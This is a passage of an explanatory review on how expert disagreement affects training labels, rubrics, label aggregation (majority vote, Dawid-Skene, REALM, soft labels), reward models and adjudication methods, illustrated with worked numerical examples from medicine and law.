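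Low entropy can't reveal such a loss, because entropy is zero whether every answer satisfies a rule or none does. He and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee that a revised rule still does what its author intended. They asked seven people whether the revisions had substantially changed the meaning, and selected revisions that most of them thought had not. But they also note that a duty to oppose torture isn't the same as a ban on promoting it, although their discussion and their list of revisions differ on which was the original wording.

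All the interpreters except those seven people were language models, and the rewriting experiment used a single model with twelve different instructions. Doctors or lawyers don't normally follow one assigned method of interpretation, and they may disagree because of their training, their past cases or their employers' policies. A revision that makes one model's interpretations agree across twelve instructions might not reduce those disagreements. The conversations also came from general chatbot use, not a professional field. A direct test would be to have several physicians apply the original and revised versions of a medical principle to the same cases.

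### Agreeing on a criterion and agreeing on an answer

A rubric replaces one broad principle with a list of narrower criteria, which should leave less to interpretation. In PRBench, the test set for law and finance, the experts who checked their colleagues' rubrics accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Akyürek and colleagues also had two experts independently judge whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion, which is closer to how a rubric is actually used. Across 101 tasks, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.589.

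These two figures can't be compared directly, because only the kappa is corrected for chance. A kappa of 0.589 would correspond to raw agreement of about 79% if the experts judged that half of the criteria were met, and about 83% if they judged that 70% were. So the experts seem to have disagreed on roughly one in five judgements of whether an answer met a criterion, but rejected only about one criterion in sixteen.

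Kappa would also be misleading for the validity check. If we assume that a rubric's author considered all its criteria valid, the author's vote never varies. Chance agreement is then 1 × 0.939, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero even if the reviewers' approval was meaningful.

Akyürek and colleagues used the grading results to choose a language model, o4-mini, as the judge for the whole test set. It agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.603, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The same model grades every answer, but where the two experts interpreted a criterion differently, it can match only one of them.

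### Rubric scores and direct comparisons

Lawyers can also judge answers without a rubric, by comparing two and choosing the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks included drafting a clause, analysing a court filing and advising a board on financing. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

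The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by changing its instructions about depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. Each lawyer used only one method per task, either scoring one answer of each level with the rubric or comparing the three answers in pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

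| | Rubric scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Pairs in which the better-quality answer won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The difference looks much bigger in the first row than in the second because the first row pools all the lawyers who judged a task. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each lawyer's chance is 54.2%.

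Individual lawyers still disagreed a lot when they compared answers directly. A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the others only 66.2% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers at each level.

The rubrics did poorly largely because their criteria rarely distinguished better answers from worse ones. Yang and colleagues compared the points that answers of different quality received on each positive criterion, and about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, if two lawyers agree that both answers cite the right statute, their agreement doesn't help identify the better answer. Qualities such as persuasive force or sound strategy are harder to turn into criteria.

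Length is another possible explanation, because the better answers were usually longer and people may prefer a longer answer even if it isn't better. The team ran 300 further comparisons that reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the advantage above chance in the original comparisons was associated with length. If that share applies to all the comparisons, the success rate without it would be about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. The estimate depends on a simple model, and some of the extra length may have been useful legal analysis. Still, the result is too uncertain to support a general claim that comparisons measure legal quality better than rubrics.

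The study tested how well comparing and scoring each recovered an order that the researchers had created through their instructions to Claude. This doesn't show that lawyers agree more when they compare than when they score, because a rubric could fail the test even if every lawyer gave the same scores. Rubrics also show why an answer lost points, an advantage the test doesn't measure.

### When finer criteria move the disagreement

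Splitting a broad judgement into narrower ones can reduce disagreement by separating questions that experts had combined differently, as in the example of Kevin, Mary and the sauce. It can also average out random mistakes. Suppose two graders disagree at random on 20% of equally weighted criteria. With four criteria, their total scores will typically differ by about 22% of the maximum. With 16 criteria, roughly the median in PRBench, the typical difference falls to 11%.

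As with averaged labels, the second benefit disappears if the disagreement is systematic. A lawyer who accepts only explicit warnings and a colleague who accepts implied ones will differ in the same direction on every criterion about risk.

Experts can also agree on every criterion and still disagree about which answer is better. For example, answer X might cite the controlling case but omit a filing deadline, while answer Y gives the deadline but omits the case.

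| | Weight for the case | Weight for the deadline | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Lawyer B | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Both lawyers agree on what each answer contains, but training on A's rubric would push a model toward answers like X, and training on B's would push it toward answers like Y. Likewise, the psychiatrists could agree on whether a response contains a disclaimer and still disagree about how many points the disclaimer is worth.

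PRBench limits this problem by asking experts to choose a level of importance before a weight. "Critically important" criteria get 8 to 10 points, "important" ones 4 to 7, and "slightly important" ones 1 to 3, with matching levels for penalties. Two experts who choose the same level can differ by only a few points. They can still choose different levels, and the scale provides no way to decide which is right.

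The number of criteria also affects the weighting. If an author splits a 5-point criterion about risk into three narrower criteria worth 5 points each, perhaps only to make grading easier, risk counts three times as much.

Experts may disagree about how detailed a rubric should be. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked three financial analysts to compare expert-written rubrics with AI-generated ones, without knowing which was which. Two analysts tended to reject the generated rubric when it gave points for inputs and intermediate steps, while the third tended to reject it when it left such steps out. The paper argues that financial institutions need their own rubrics anyway, because they differ in what evidence they permit and how they define risk.

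The same study gives a rough idea of how much the choice of rubric can matter. One panel of three language models scored eight answers to each of 50 financial questions twice, once with the expert's rubric and once with the generated one. Each answer's two scores differed by 19 percentage points on average. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.616, which means the two rubrics ranked about one in five pairs of answers in opposite orders, ignoring ties.

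Since the answers and the judges stayed the same, the differences must come mainly from the rubrics. Each of the three analysts preferred the AI-generated rubrics overall, and some of the expert rubrics contained errors, which makes poor AI-generated rubrics a less likely cause. The comparison doesn't show whether rubrics written separately by two experts would differ more or less than these did. To find out, researchers would need to have several experts write rubrics for the same questions and then score the same answers with each rubric.

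## Combining conflicting labels by vote or statistical model

Clearer rules and rubrics settle only some disagreements, and most training methods need one answer per case. When experts disagree, developers usually take a majority vote. They can instead use a statistical model that estimates how reliable each expert is and gives the more reliable ones more weight. They can also train on the proportions of the experts' answers without choosing one, or have the experts discuss the case, which the next section covers.

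### How much a vote depends on the panel

Suppose 60% of a profession would say yes to a borderline case and 40% would say no. A panel of three, drawn at random, returns "no" if at most one member says yes. The probability of this is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.35

A panel of eleven returns "no" about 25% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. If 90% of the profession would say yes, even a panel of three would return "no" less than 3% of the time. Small panels are therefore much less reliable on contested cases than on clear ones.

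The same problem affects testing. Two panels of three would give the 60–40 case different labels 46% of the time, and two panels of eleven would do so 37% of the time. A model that had learned one panel's votes perfectly would be marked wrong on many contested cases if another panel labelled the test cases. If the same panel labelled both the training and the test cases, the model would score very well, but its score wouldn't show how much depended on the choice of panel.

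How the developer assigns the cases also matters. If a new panel of three labels each case, about 65% of cases like this one get the label "yes", and the model will probably learn to answer yes. If the same three people label every case, there is a 35% chance that the model learns to answer no every time.

### Eight radiologists, 56 possible panels

CheXpert is a large public collection of chest X-rays. Eight radiologists labelled its 500 test images for 14 classes, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. According to Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko (2019), in *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations*, the official "gold" label is the majority vote of five radiologists chosen at random from the eight.

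Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, drew other panels of five from the same eight radiologists, took each panel's majority vote, and measured how well the resulting gold labels agreed. Agreement was above 90% for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and for medical devices visible in the image. It was low for pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where the gold label depended heavily on which radiologists were on the panel.

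The choice of panel can change an image's label only if the radiologists are closely split. Eight radiologists can form 56 panels of five. If they split 6–2 on an image, no panel can return the minority answer, because that takes three votes. If they split 5–3, 10 of the 56 panels (18%) return the minority answer, and if they split 4–4, half return each answer. Comparing these panels understates how much two unrelated panels would differ, because any two share at least two members, and about three on average.

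If few of the images show a pneumothorax, the high agreement on it consists mostly of shared "no" answers, which is why Abdalla and Fine also calculated kappas. The radiologists saw no patient histories or earlier scans, and having them might have made some of the votes more stable. Abdalla and Fine had no data on how certain the radiologists were of their labels.

Voting also can't fix a poor list of classes. Abdalla and Fine compared the classes used by CheXpert, another public X-ray collection and a commercial product, and found little overlap. They recommend that developers justify their choice of classes, report how noisy each class's labels are, and, where appropriate, train on the proportion of experts who gave each answer.

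### Weighting experts by their reliability

A plain vote counts a careful expert and a careless one equally. In the intensive-care study, a vote of only the consultants with the most learnable labels did better than a vote of all eleven. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard way to weight experts in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working with patient records, in which several clinicians may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer.

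The model has three sets of unknowns, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) set out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*:

- the share of all cases that belong to each class
- an *error matrix* for each expert, which gives the probability of every label for every true class
- the true class of each case

An error matrix can describe particular habits, such as often mistaking N1 sleep for N2 but rarely the reverse. Given the shares and the matrices, the probability that a case belongs to class k is proportional to

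πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × … × θₙₖ

Here πₖ is the share of cases in class k, and each θ is the probability that an expert would give the label they gave if k were the true class. Multiplying the θs is correct only if the experts' errors are independent once the true class is known. The model also assumes that every case has exactly one true class and that each expert's error rates stay the same from case to case.

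For example, suppose yes and no are equally common. Expert A, who is right 90% of the time, says yes. B and C, who are each right 60% of the time, say no.

| If the true answer is | Share | A says yes | B says no | C says no | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.072 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.018 |

The probability of "yes" is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8, although a majority vote would return "no". With these accuracies, "no" would become more probable than "yes" only if at least six experts like B and C disagreed with A.

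### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Nobody has told the developer that A is right 90% of the time. Dawid and Skene estimate such figures from the labels alone, with a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes its two alternating steps, which need a starting point such as the majority vote:

1. Treat the current answers as correct, and calculate each class's share and each expert's error rates from them. If an answer is uncertain, count the case partly towards each class.
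2. Use those shares and error rates to recalculate the probability of each class for every case.

The procedure repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing. Suppose experts A, B and C label 100 cases and all agree on 34. A is outvoted on 18, and B and C on 24 each. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that yes and no are equally common and that each expert is equally accurate on both.

If the majority vote is treated as correct, A is right in 82% of cases and B and C in 76%. With these accuracies, the probability that A is right when B and C both disagree with A is only 31%. Recalculating the accuracies raises this probability to 41%. As the procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", is repeated, the probability passes 50% on the sixth round and eventually settles at 80%, with accuracies of 90% for A and 60% for B and C, as in the example above.

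The agreement between pairs explains the result. A agrees with B and with C on 58 cases each, but B and C agree with each other on only 52, barely more than two people guessing would. If B and C were both reliable, they would agree more often. In the best-fitting estimates, A is accurate and the other two are weak.

A second solution fits the data equally well, because the three experts would produce exactly the same labels if A were right 10% of the time, B and C were right 40% of the time, and every true answer were reversed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the analyst therefore has to assume which solution is correct, for instance by specifying that a particular expert does better than chance. Starting from the majority vote similarly assumes that the panel as a whole does better than chance.

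Another problem is that an expert who labelled only five cases of a rare class, all correctly, receives an estimated accuracy of exactly 100%. One contrary label from that expert can then overrule any number of colleagues, because it makes the product for their answer zero. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by adding the equivalent of eight imaginary earlier labels per class, 60% of them correct, which lowers this expert's estimate to about (5 + 4.8) / (5 + 8) = 75%. They also describe a hierarchical version in which the estimates for experts with few labels draw on data from the rest of the panel.

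When its assumptions hold, the model improves on voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, all more likely to miss a true "yes" than a true "no", and two of whom gave mostly wrong answers. With three labels per item, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1%. In a separate simulation without the two bad annotators, Dawid-Skene's advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. A panel of qualified professionals is probably closer to this second simulation, although real experts' errors are less independent than simulated ones.

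### Experts who make the same mistakes

Independence is the least plausible assumption for experts, who share textbooks, teachers and guidelines. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time and B and C 60%, but B and C trained together and now always give the same answer. They agree with each other on all 100 cases, and each still agrees with A on 58. The best-fitting accuracy estimates are now 100% for B and C and 58% for A. Nobody's accuracy has changed, but whenever A is right and B and C are wrong, the combined label is now wrong.

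*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to estimate an upper limit on how often two AI models would agree on a false claim. It found that some pairs exceeded their limit because the calculation had counted agreement on false claims as evidence that the claims were true.

Adding more experts does not necessarily help. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that a method that assumes independence can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges vote, even if each judge does better than chance. Their alternative adds a term for each pair of judges:

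log-odds of yes = b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

J is 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no vote. If two judges tend to say yes together when the true answer is no, their b is negative, and their joint yes counts for less than two separate yes votes. If the dependence between judges is the same for both true answers, the pair terms cancel and a weighted vote is enough, as long as the weights account for the dependence.

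This method outperformed the older ones when six language models judged relevance, toxicity and summaries. It would be harder to fit to human panels, since eight radiologists already form 28 pairs and many findings are rare. Like averaging, it can't detect an error that the whole panel shares.

### Some cases are harder than others

Dawid-Skene gives an expert the same error rates on a textbook case and on a blurred image. An extension called GLAD adds a number for each case. The probability that an expert labels a case correctly becomes

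1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the expert's ability and β is how easy the case is. If A has an ability of 2.2 and B and C have 0.4, their accuracies are 90% and 60% on a case with β = 1. On a much harder case, with β = 0.2, they fall to 61% and 52%. When A says yes and the others say no, the probability of yes is then 57% instead of 80%. The answer is the same, but the developer can see that the label deserves little confidence.

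GLAD still assumes one true answer, so it treats a split panel as a sign that the item is hard to label. That can be misleading when experts apply different standards. The psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers, for example, may each have found the responses easy to rate.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities further. In its basic model, a label equals the true value plus an error with three parts: the difficulty of the case, the labeller's lasting tendencies, and temporary influences such as fatigue. In its extended model, different labellers can have different true answers for the same case. Chew and colleagues also offer a test of which model suits a dataset better, and argue that the result should guide whether developers combine the labels, model each labeller separately or train on the distribution of answers.

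### Learning reliability while training the model

Voting and Dawid-Skene both need several labels for each case, but many projects can afford only one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this requirement by estimating each annotator's reliability while they train the language model itself. Their formula treats a label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

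P(label) = β × P(model gives that label) + (1 − β) / K

K is the number of possible answers, and β is the annotator's reliability, from 0 (pure guessing) to 1 (completely reliable). Training adjusts the model and every annotator's β together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Suppose the model gives an annotator's yes a probability of 0.1 on a yes-or-no question. If β is 1, the formula gives 0.1, and training pushes the model strongly towards yes. If β is 0.2, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 / 2 = 0.42. The label is no longer very surprising, and the push towards yes is about 20 times weaker. An annotator whose labels keep contradicting what the model has learned from everyone else ends up with a low β, even if no two annotators labelled the same case.

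Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four datasets labeled by real annotators. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 250 million parameters trained on all the labels. "Plain training" treats every annotator's label as equally reliable.

| Task | Plain training | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM | Trained on the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
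| Toxic comments | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Emotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

With only one label per item, REALM reached 92.4% on personal attacks, compared with 84.7% for plain training. Voting and Dawid-Skene could not be used in that setting.

These gains probably overstate how much the method would help a panel of professionals. The pools included only the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels, such as the 150 best and 150 worst for the personal-attack data. The emotion labels came from trained raters of similar quality, who are more like qualified experts, and REALM brought no benefit there.

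In a simulation with one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time, Dawid-Skene did worse than plain training on all five question sets, because its estimates followed the unreliable majority. On biomedical questions, Dawid-Skene reached 18.6%, plain training 35.2% and REALM 60.8%. REALM probably did better because a pretrained language model has information about the questions from its training text, independent of the annotators. This could hurt when an expert is right and the conventional answer in that text is wrong. The simulation is extreme, since annotators who are right 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question do far worse than guessing.

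REALM gives each annotator a single β per task. A radiologist who labels fractures very accurately but labels pneumonia unusually gets the same β for both if they belong to the same task. The formula also can't distinguish a careless expert from a careful one who applies a standard that few others share, because both give labels that the model fails to predict.

### When there is no single right answer

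The statistical models are misleading when qualified people can legitimately give different answers. For example, twelve experts, each assumed to be right 75% of the time, might split 7–5 in favour of yes. Each yes multiplies the odds that yes is correct by 3 and each no divides them by 3, so the two extra yes votes give odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. If 120 experts split 70–50, the share who say yes is the same, but the odds are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. This calculation is right if one answer is true and the experts err independently, but if the profession is divided on the question, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of how divided it is.

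Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found this effect in two collections of chatbot conversations that many people had rated as safe or unsafe. In the collection with the more complete ratings, Dawid-Skene assigned one answer a probability above 0.99 for 98% of the conversations. It estimated that raters recognised truly safe conversations only 50 to 61% of the time, so it treated much of the minority's opinion as incompetence. Kohli judged the method against the raters' full distribution of answers, and acknowledges that this penalises Dawid-Skene for doing what its designers intended. The test measures how much disagreement the method removes, but not whether that disagreement was legitimate.

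### Training on the whole distribution

Developers can keep the disagreement by using the experts' proportions as the training target, often called a *soft label*. For the sleep epoch that twelve experts scored, the target would be 58% N2, 33% N1 and 8% wake. Training then minimises

Σ hₖ log(hₖ / pₖ)

where hₖ is the share of experts who chose class k and pₖ is the model's probability for it. This quantity, the *KL divergence*, is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A model that gave N2 a probability of 98% would be heavily penalised, mainly because it almost ruled out an answer that a third of the experts gave.

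Kohli tested soft labels on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A cheaper alternative, *label smoothing*, moves the same amount of probability from the majority label to the other labels in every case. The table shows the results for a mid-sized language model, with those for label smoothing given as a range across five strengths.

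| Training target | Accuracy against majority label | KL divergence | Correlation between model's uncertainty and human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed majority label | 76.2–77.5% | 0.175–0.201 | 0.446–0.489 |
| Full distribution | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The difference in accuracy between the majority label and the full distribution could be due to chance. The main benefit, shown in the last column, is that the model got better at recognising which cases divide people. Smoothing couldn't provide this, since it adds the same uncertainty to clear and ambiguous cases. The results also held when Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the annotators and tested against labels from the other 20.

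Preserving disagreement takes more labels than most projects collect. With three annotators per case, the model achieved 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence but only 51% of the possible improvement in recognising contested cases. With ten annotators, the figures were 91% and 74%, and with fifty, both reached 98%. None of these studies collected comparable numbers of expert labels for medical or legal tasks, so the thresholds may be different there.

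Soft labels record how many people gave each answer, but not who gave it. A 50–50 split may come from experts who were all unsure, or from two groups that are each certain and consistent. If half the psychiatrists on a panel always require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, a model that reproduces their proportions will disclose this in half its responses, which satisfies neither group. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite earlier work that keeps each annotator's judgments separate. One method trains a model to predict each annotator's label, and another, *jury learning*, lets whoever deploys the system choose which mix of annotators the system should represent.

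### Why a forced decision brings the choice back

Some decisions require a single answer, such as which sleep stage to assign to each epoch in a sleep report or whether to refer a patient. If the system always picks the most probable class, even a model that has perfectly learned the proportions of a panel's labels gives the same answer as the panel's majority vote. If 60% of a profession would say "yes" and 40% "no", a system trained on a random panel of eleven would still answer "no" about 25% of the time.

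The proportions also allow other decision rules. A hospital could send every case with less than 80% agreement to a doctor, or refer a patient whenever at least 20% of experts would. But these proportions measure how many experts would call the disease present, not the patient's chance of having it. If they did measure that chance, a 20% cut-off would make sense when missing a disease is four times as harmful as a needless referral. If one radiologist in five has an unusually low threshold for diagnosing pneumonia, 20% of the panel may report it on an image that shows almost no sign of it. The developer still has to choose a cut-off, and that choice decides the contested cases.

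### Pooled preferences in reward models

Most reward models that learn from experts' choices between two answers use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each answer a score r and sets

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. Because each answer gets only one score, the model can only represent a split between experts as randomness in their choices, as though they all shared the same scores.

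Suppose psychiatrists compare three replies to a person in distress. X is warm but doesn't include a disclosure that it comes from an AI. Y is less warm and Z is cold, but both include the disclosure. Sixty percent of the psychiatrists care most about warmth and rank the replies X, Y, Z. The other 40% insist on disclosure and rank them Y, Z, X.

| | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Total | Fitted score |
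|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

X wins both its comparisons, but the reward model scores Y higher. It predicts that 42% of psychiatrists would choose X over Y, when 60% do. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains the general pattern. When a reward model is trained on the pooled choices of people with different standards, and all pairs appear equally often, it ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that adds up how often each answer beats the others, as in the "Total" column.

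Y is a reasonable compromise, since every psychiatrist ranks it first or second. But nobody chose compromise as the rule, and Y wins only because the dataset includes Z, which no psychiatrist ranks first. Without Z, X would win. The ranking can therefore change with the answers a developer happens to include, even if the experts' opinions stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of one. X would then get a wide range, and the developer could see that people judge it by different standards. In the paper's experiments on chatbots, using these ranges made models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

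*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding near-copies of an answer to the dataset can substantially change the scores that standard reward modelling produces. The paper's method reduces this effect by giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. This would stop ten versions of Z from counting ten times, but one Z would still be enough to put Y ahead of X.

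*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares training methods by how far they can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time, has the best worst-case guarantee, while standard reward modelling can do much worse.

Methods that estimate reliability are less promising here. A comparison has only two possible answers, and Ghiasvand and colleagues found that REALM had trouble estimating reliability on such questions, giving an annotator who was right 90% of the time a β of only 0.28 to 0.44. Even a better estimate wouldn't help with the three replies, because both groups of psychiatrists are perfectly consistent.

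Nash learning would choose X every time, because X beats each of the others 60–40. The 40% of psychiatrists who insist on disclosure would then always get the reply they rank last. A developer who thinks disclosure should be compulsory would have to add that rule to the system separately, because the comparisons alone can't show which group's standard should apply.

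## Resolving disagreement through discussion and adjudication

In *adjudication*, the experts or a senior colleague return to a disputed case, consider the reasons on each side and settle on a label. This takes far more time than combining the experts' answers with a vote or statistical model, but it can uncover causes of disagreement that the labels alone don't reveal, such as an overlooked lesion or an ambiguous instruction.

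### From independent labels to a better guideline

A complete procedure has six steps:

1. Each expert labels the cases alone.
2. The team picks out the cases on which the labels differ.
3. The experts explain their labels, ideally by pointing to evidence in the case and to the rule that applies.
4. Each expert keeps or changes the label.
5. The team records the outcome, the original labels and the reasons.
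6. If the same dispute keeps returning, the team rewrites the guideline and checks earlier labels against the new wording.

The second step saves time but assumes that the labels annotators agree on are right. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) tested that assumption on chatbot answers to medical questions. Annotators marked factual errors, and GPT-5 then looked for errors too. Of the 834 passages sent to adjudication, 389 were there only because GPT-5 had flagged something the annotators had not. When GPT-5 flagged an error, medical adjudicators agreed about 90% of the time. The adjudicators saw only suspicious passages, which may have made them readier to find errors, but the annotators had clearly missed many.

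By contrast, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of a national eye-screening programme, left some images unadjudicated. When the algorithm and the human grader agreed on one of these images, their shared grade became the reference answer, so any mistake they both made counted as correct.

The sixth step uses individual disputes to improve the instructions. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a senior expert rules on each disputed item while the team looks for patterns. If experts keep disagreeing about one standard, its definition may be ambiguous or its rating scale may divide cases in the wrong places. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts label and explain passages that several language models disagree on, and another model uses the explanations to revise the labelling instructions.

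### A ruling, a meeting or anonymous rounds

The simplest way to settle a dispute is to have a senior expert rule on it. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about cancer patients' records, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. The haematologist also noted whether each disagreement would have changed a clinical decision, which separates trivial disputes from important ones. But the team dropped questions that both annotators or the haematologist declined to answer, so the remaining questions were probably easier than those in real work.

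A ruling also replaces two people's standards with one person's. Cecil and Freedman had two adjudicators judge some of the same passages. Pairs of medical experts differed on 22 of 114 passages (19%), and pairs of fact-checkers on 66 of 203 (33%). Cecil and Freedman therefore advise against treating a single ruling as definitive.

Experts in a panel discussion can question one another directly and often finish within hours, but their personalities can interfere. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) first watched three sleep technologists discuss disputed epochs in front of a shared screen. Jokes about one another's scoring style distracted the group, and the discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. Similar problems appeared when the same three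 met by video.

The *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to avoid this. Experts submit answers and reasons anonymously, a facilitator summarises them, and everyone can revise their answers in the next round. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) used a variant to rank pieces of program code by how hard they are to understand. The researchers listed every conflict between the experts' rankings, with the reasons on each side. The experts read anonymised summaries, revised their rankings, and later discussed the remaining conflicts with one another. The process ended when all the rankings matched or after three rounds, each with a nominal limit of a week.

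Delphi is slow, and the OTexts textbook chapter *The Delphi method* warns that a panel may lose interest if consensus takes too long. The summaries can also lose detail. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) criticises consensus methods for dropping the conditions that experts attach to their answers. For example, "yes, if the patient is already on a ventilator" can end up as "yes".

Many projects combine these methods. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts discussed their disagreements after a first round of labelling, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.11 to 0.17 higher in the second round. A third doctor settled the remaining disputes.

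### Eleven clinicians and eleven large disputes

The main test of IS-DELPHI, the tool for discussing conflicting labels in pairs, appeared in 2020. Eleven intensive-care clinicians in Glasgow each labelled the same 60 patient records from A (relatively well) to E (extremely sick). On average, any two clinicians disagreed on 31.69 of the 60 records.

Most of these differences were of only one category, which Sleeman and colleagues consider common in this field. They concentrated on large disputes, in which the labels were at least two categories apart. A program then chose five pairs of clinicians to minimize the number of large disputes while leaving each pair at least two.

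| | Pairs | Average disagreements | Average large disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 clinicians | 55 | 31.7 | 7.0 |
| Without clinician P11 | 45 | 27.8 | 2.8 |
| Pairs chosen for discussion | 5 | 24.2 | 2.2 |

The members of each pair took turns changing labels and leaving comments online. The tool showed the partner's name, so the exchange lacked the anonymity of a true Delphi process.

The five pairs discussed 11 large disputes. Seven ended in full agreement and four ended one category apart. In three of the seven agreements, one clinician moved two categories, and in the other four, each clinician moved one. The pairs also changed labels in 44 of their 110 smaller disagreements, although one pair accounted for 21 of the 44 and another changed none.

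Sleeman and colleagues count all 11 disputes as resolved because they treat neighbouring categories as a match. But they had told the clinicians beforehand that a one-category difference could count as equivalent, so the clinicians had little reason to agree on the exact category.

The way the pairs were chosen also made success more likely. Across all 55 possible pairs there were 385 large disputes, and the discussions covered only 3% of them. P11 was involved in 261 (68%) but had no partner, because the number of clinicians was odd and the program chose pairs to minimise disputes. P11 agreed with each colleague on only about 11 of the 60 records, roughly what random labelling would produce. This clinician may have misunderstood the scale or applied a very different standard, and a discussion would have been a good way to find out. The study shows that clinicians who already mostly agree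 can settle their few large differences, but not what happens when their standards are far apart.

### Discovery or compromise?

The published log covers one record that clinician P02 had labelled E and P05 had labelled C. P02 pointed out that the patient had low oxygen saturation despite receiving the maximum concentration of oxygen, along with a fairly fast heart rate and low-to-normal blood pressure. P05 agreed, but saw no obvious need to support the circulation and pictured a patient with failing lungs who needed a breathing tube. P05 added that the blood pressure might be an early sign of circulatory trouble, but that this was hard to assume without more data.

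P02 replied that the patient might already have a breathing tube. But because the patient needed no drugs to support the circulation, P02 was happy to change to D. P05 answered that D "seems fair given both our 'angles'". Both changed their labels about half an hour after the first comment.

P02's change looks at least partly like a discovery. The lack of circulatory drugs is a good reason not to choose E, the category for patients who need considerable support. P02 could have seen this from the start, but seems to have given it more weight after P05's comment. P05's change looks more like a compromise, because P05 mentioned fairness rather than any particular fact. Sleeman and colleagues also call D a compromise. D is the only category between C and E, so two clinicians who start there and each move one category toward the other will always agree on D, whether or not it best describes the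 patient.

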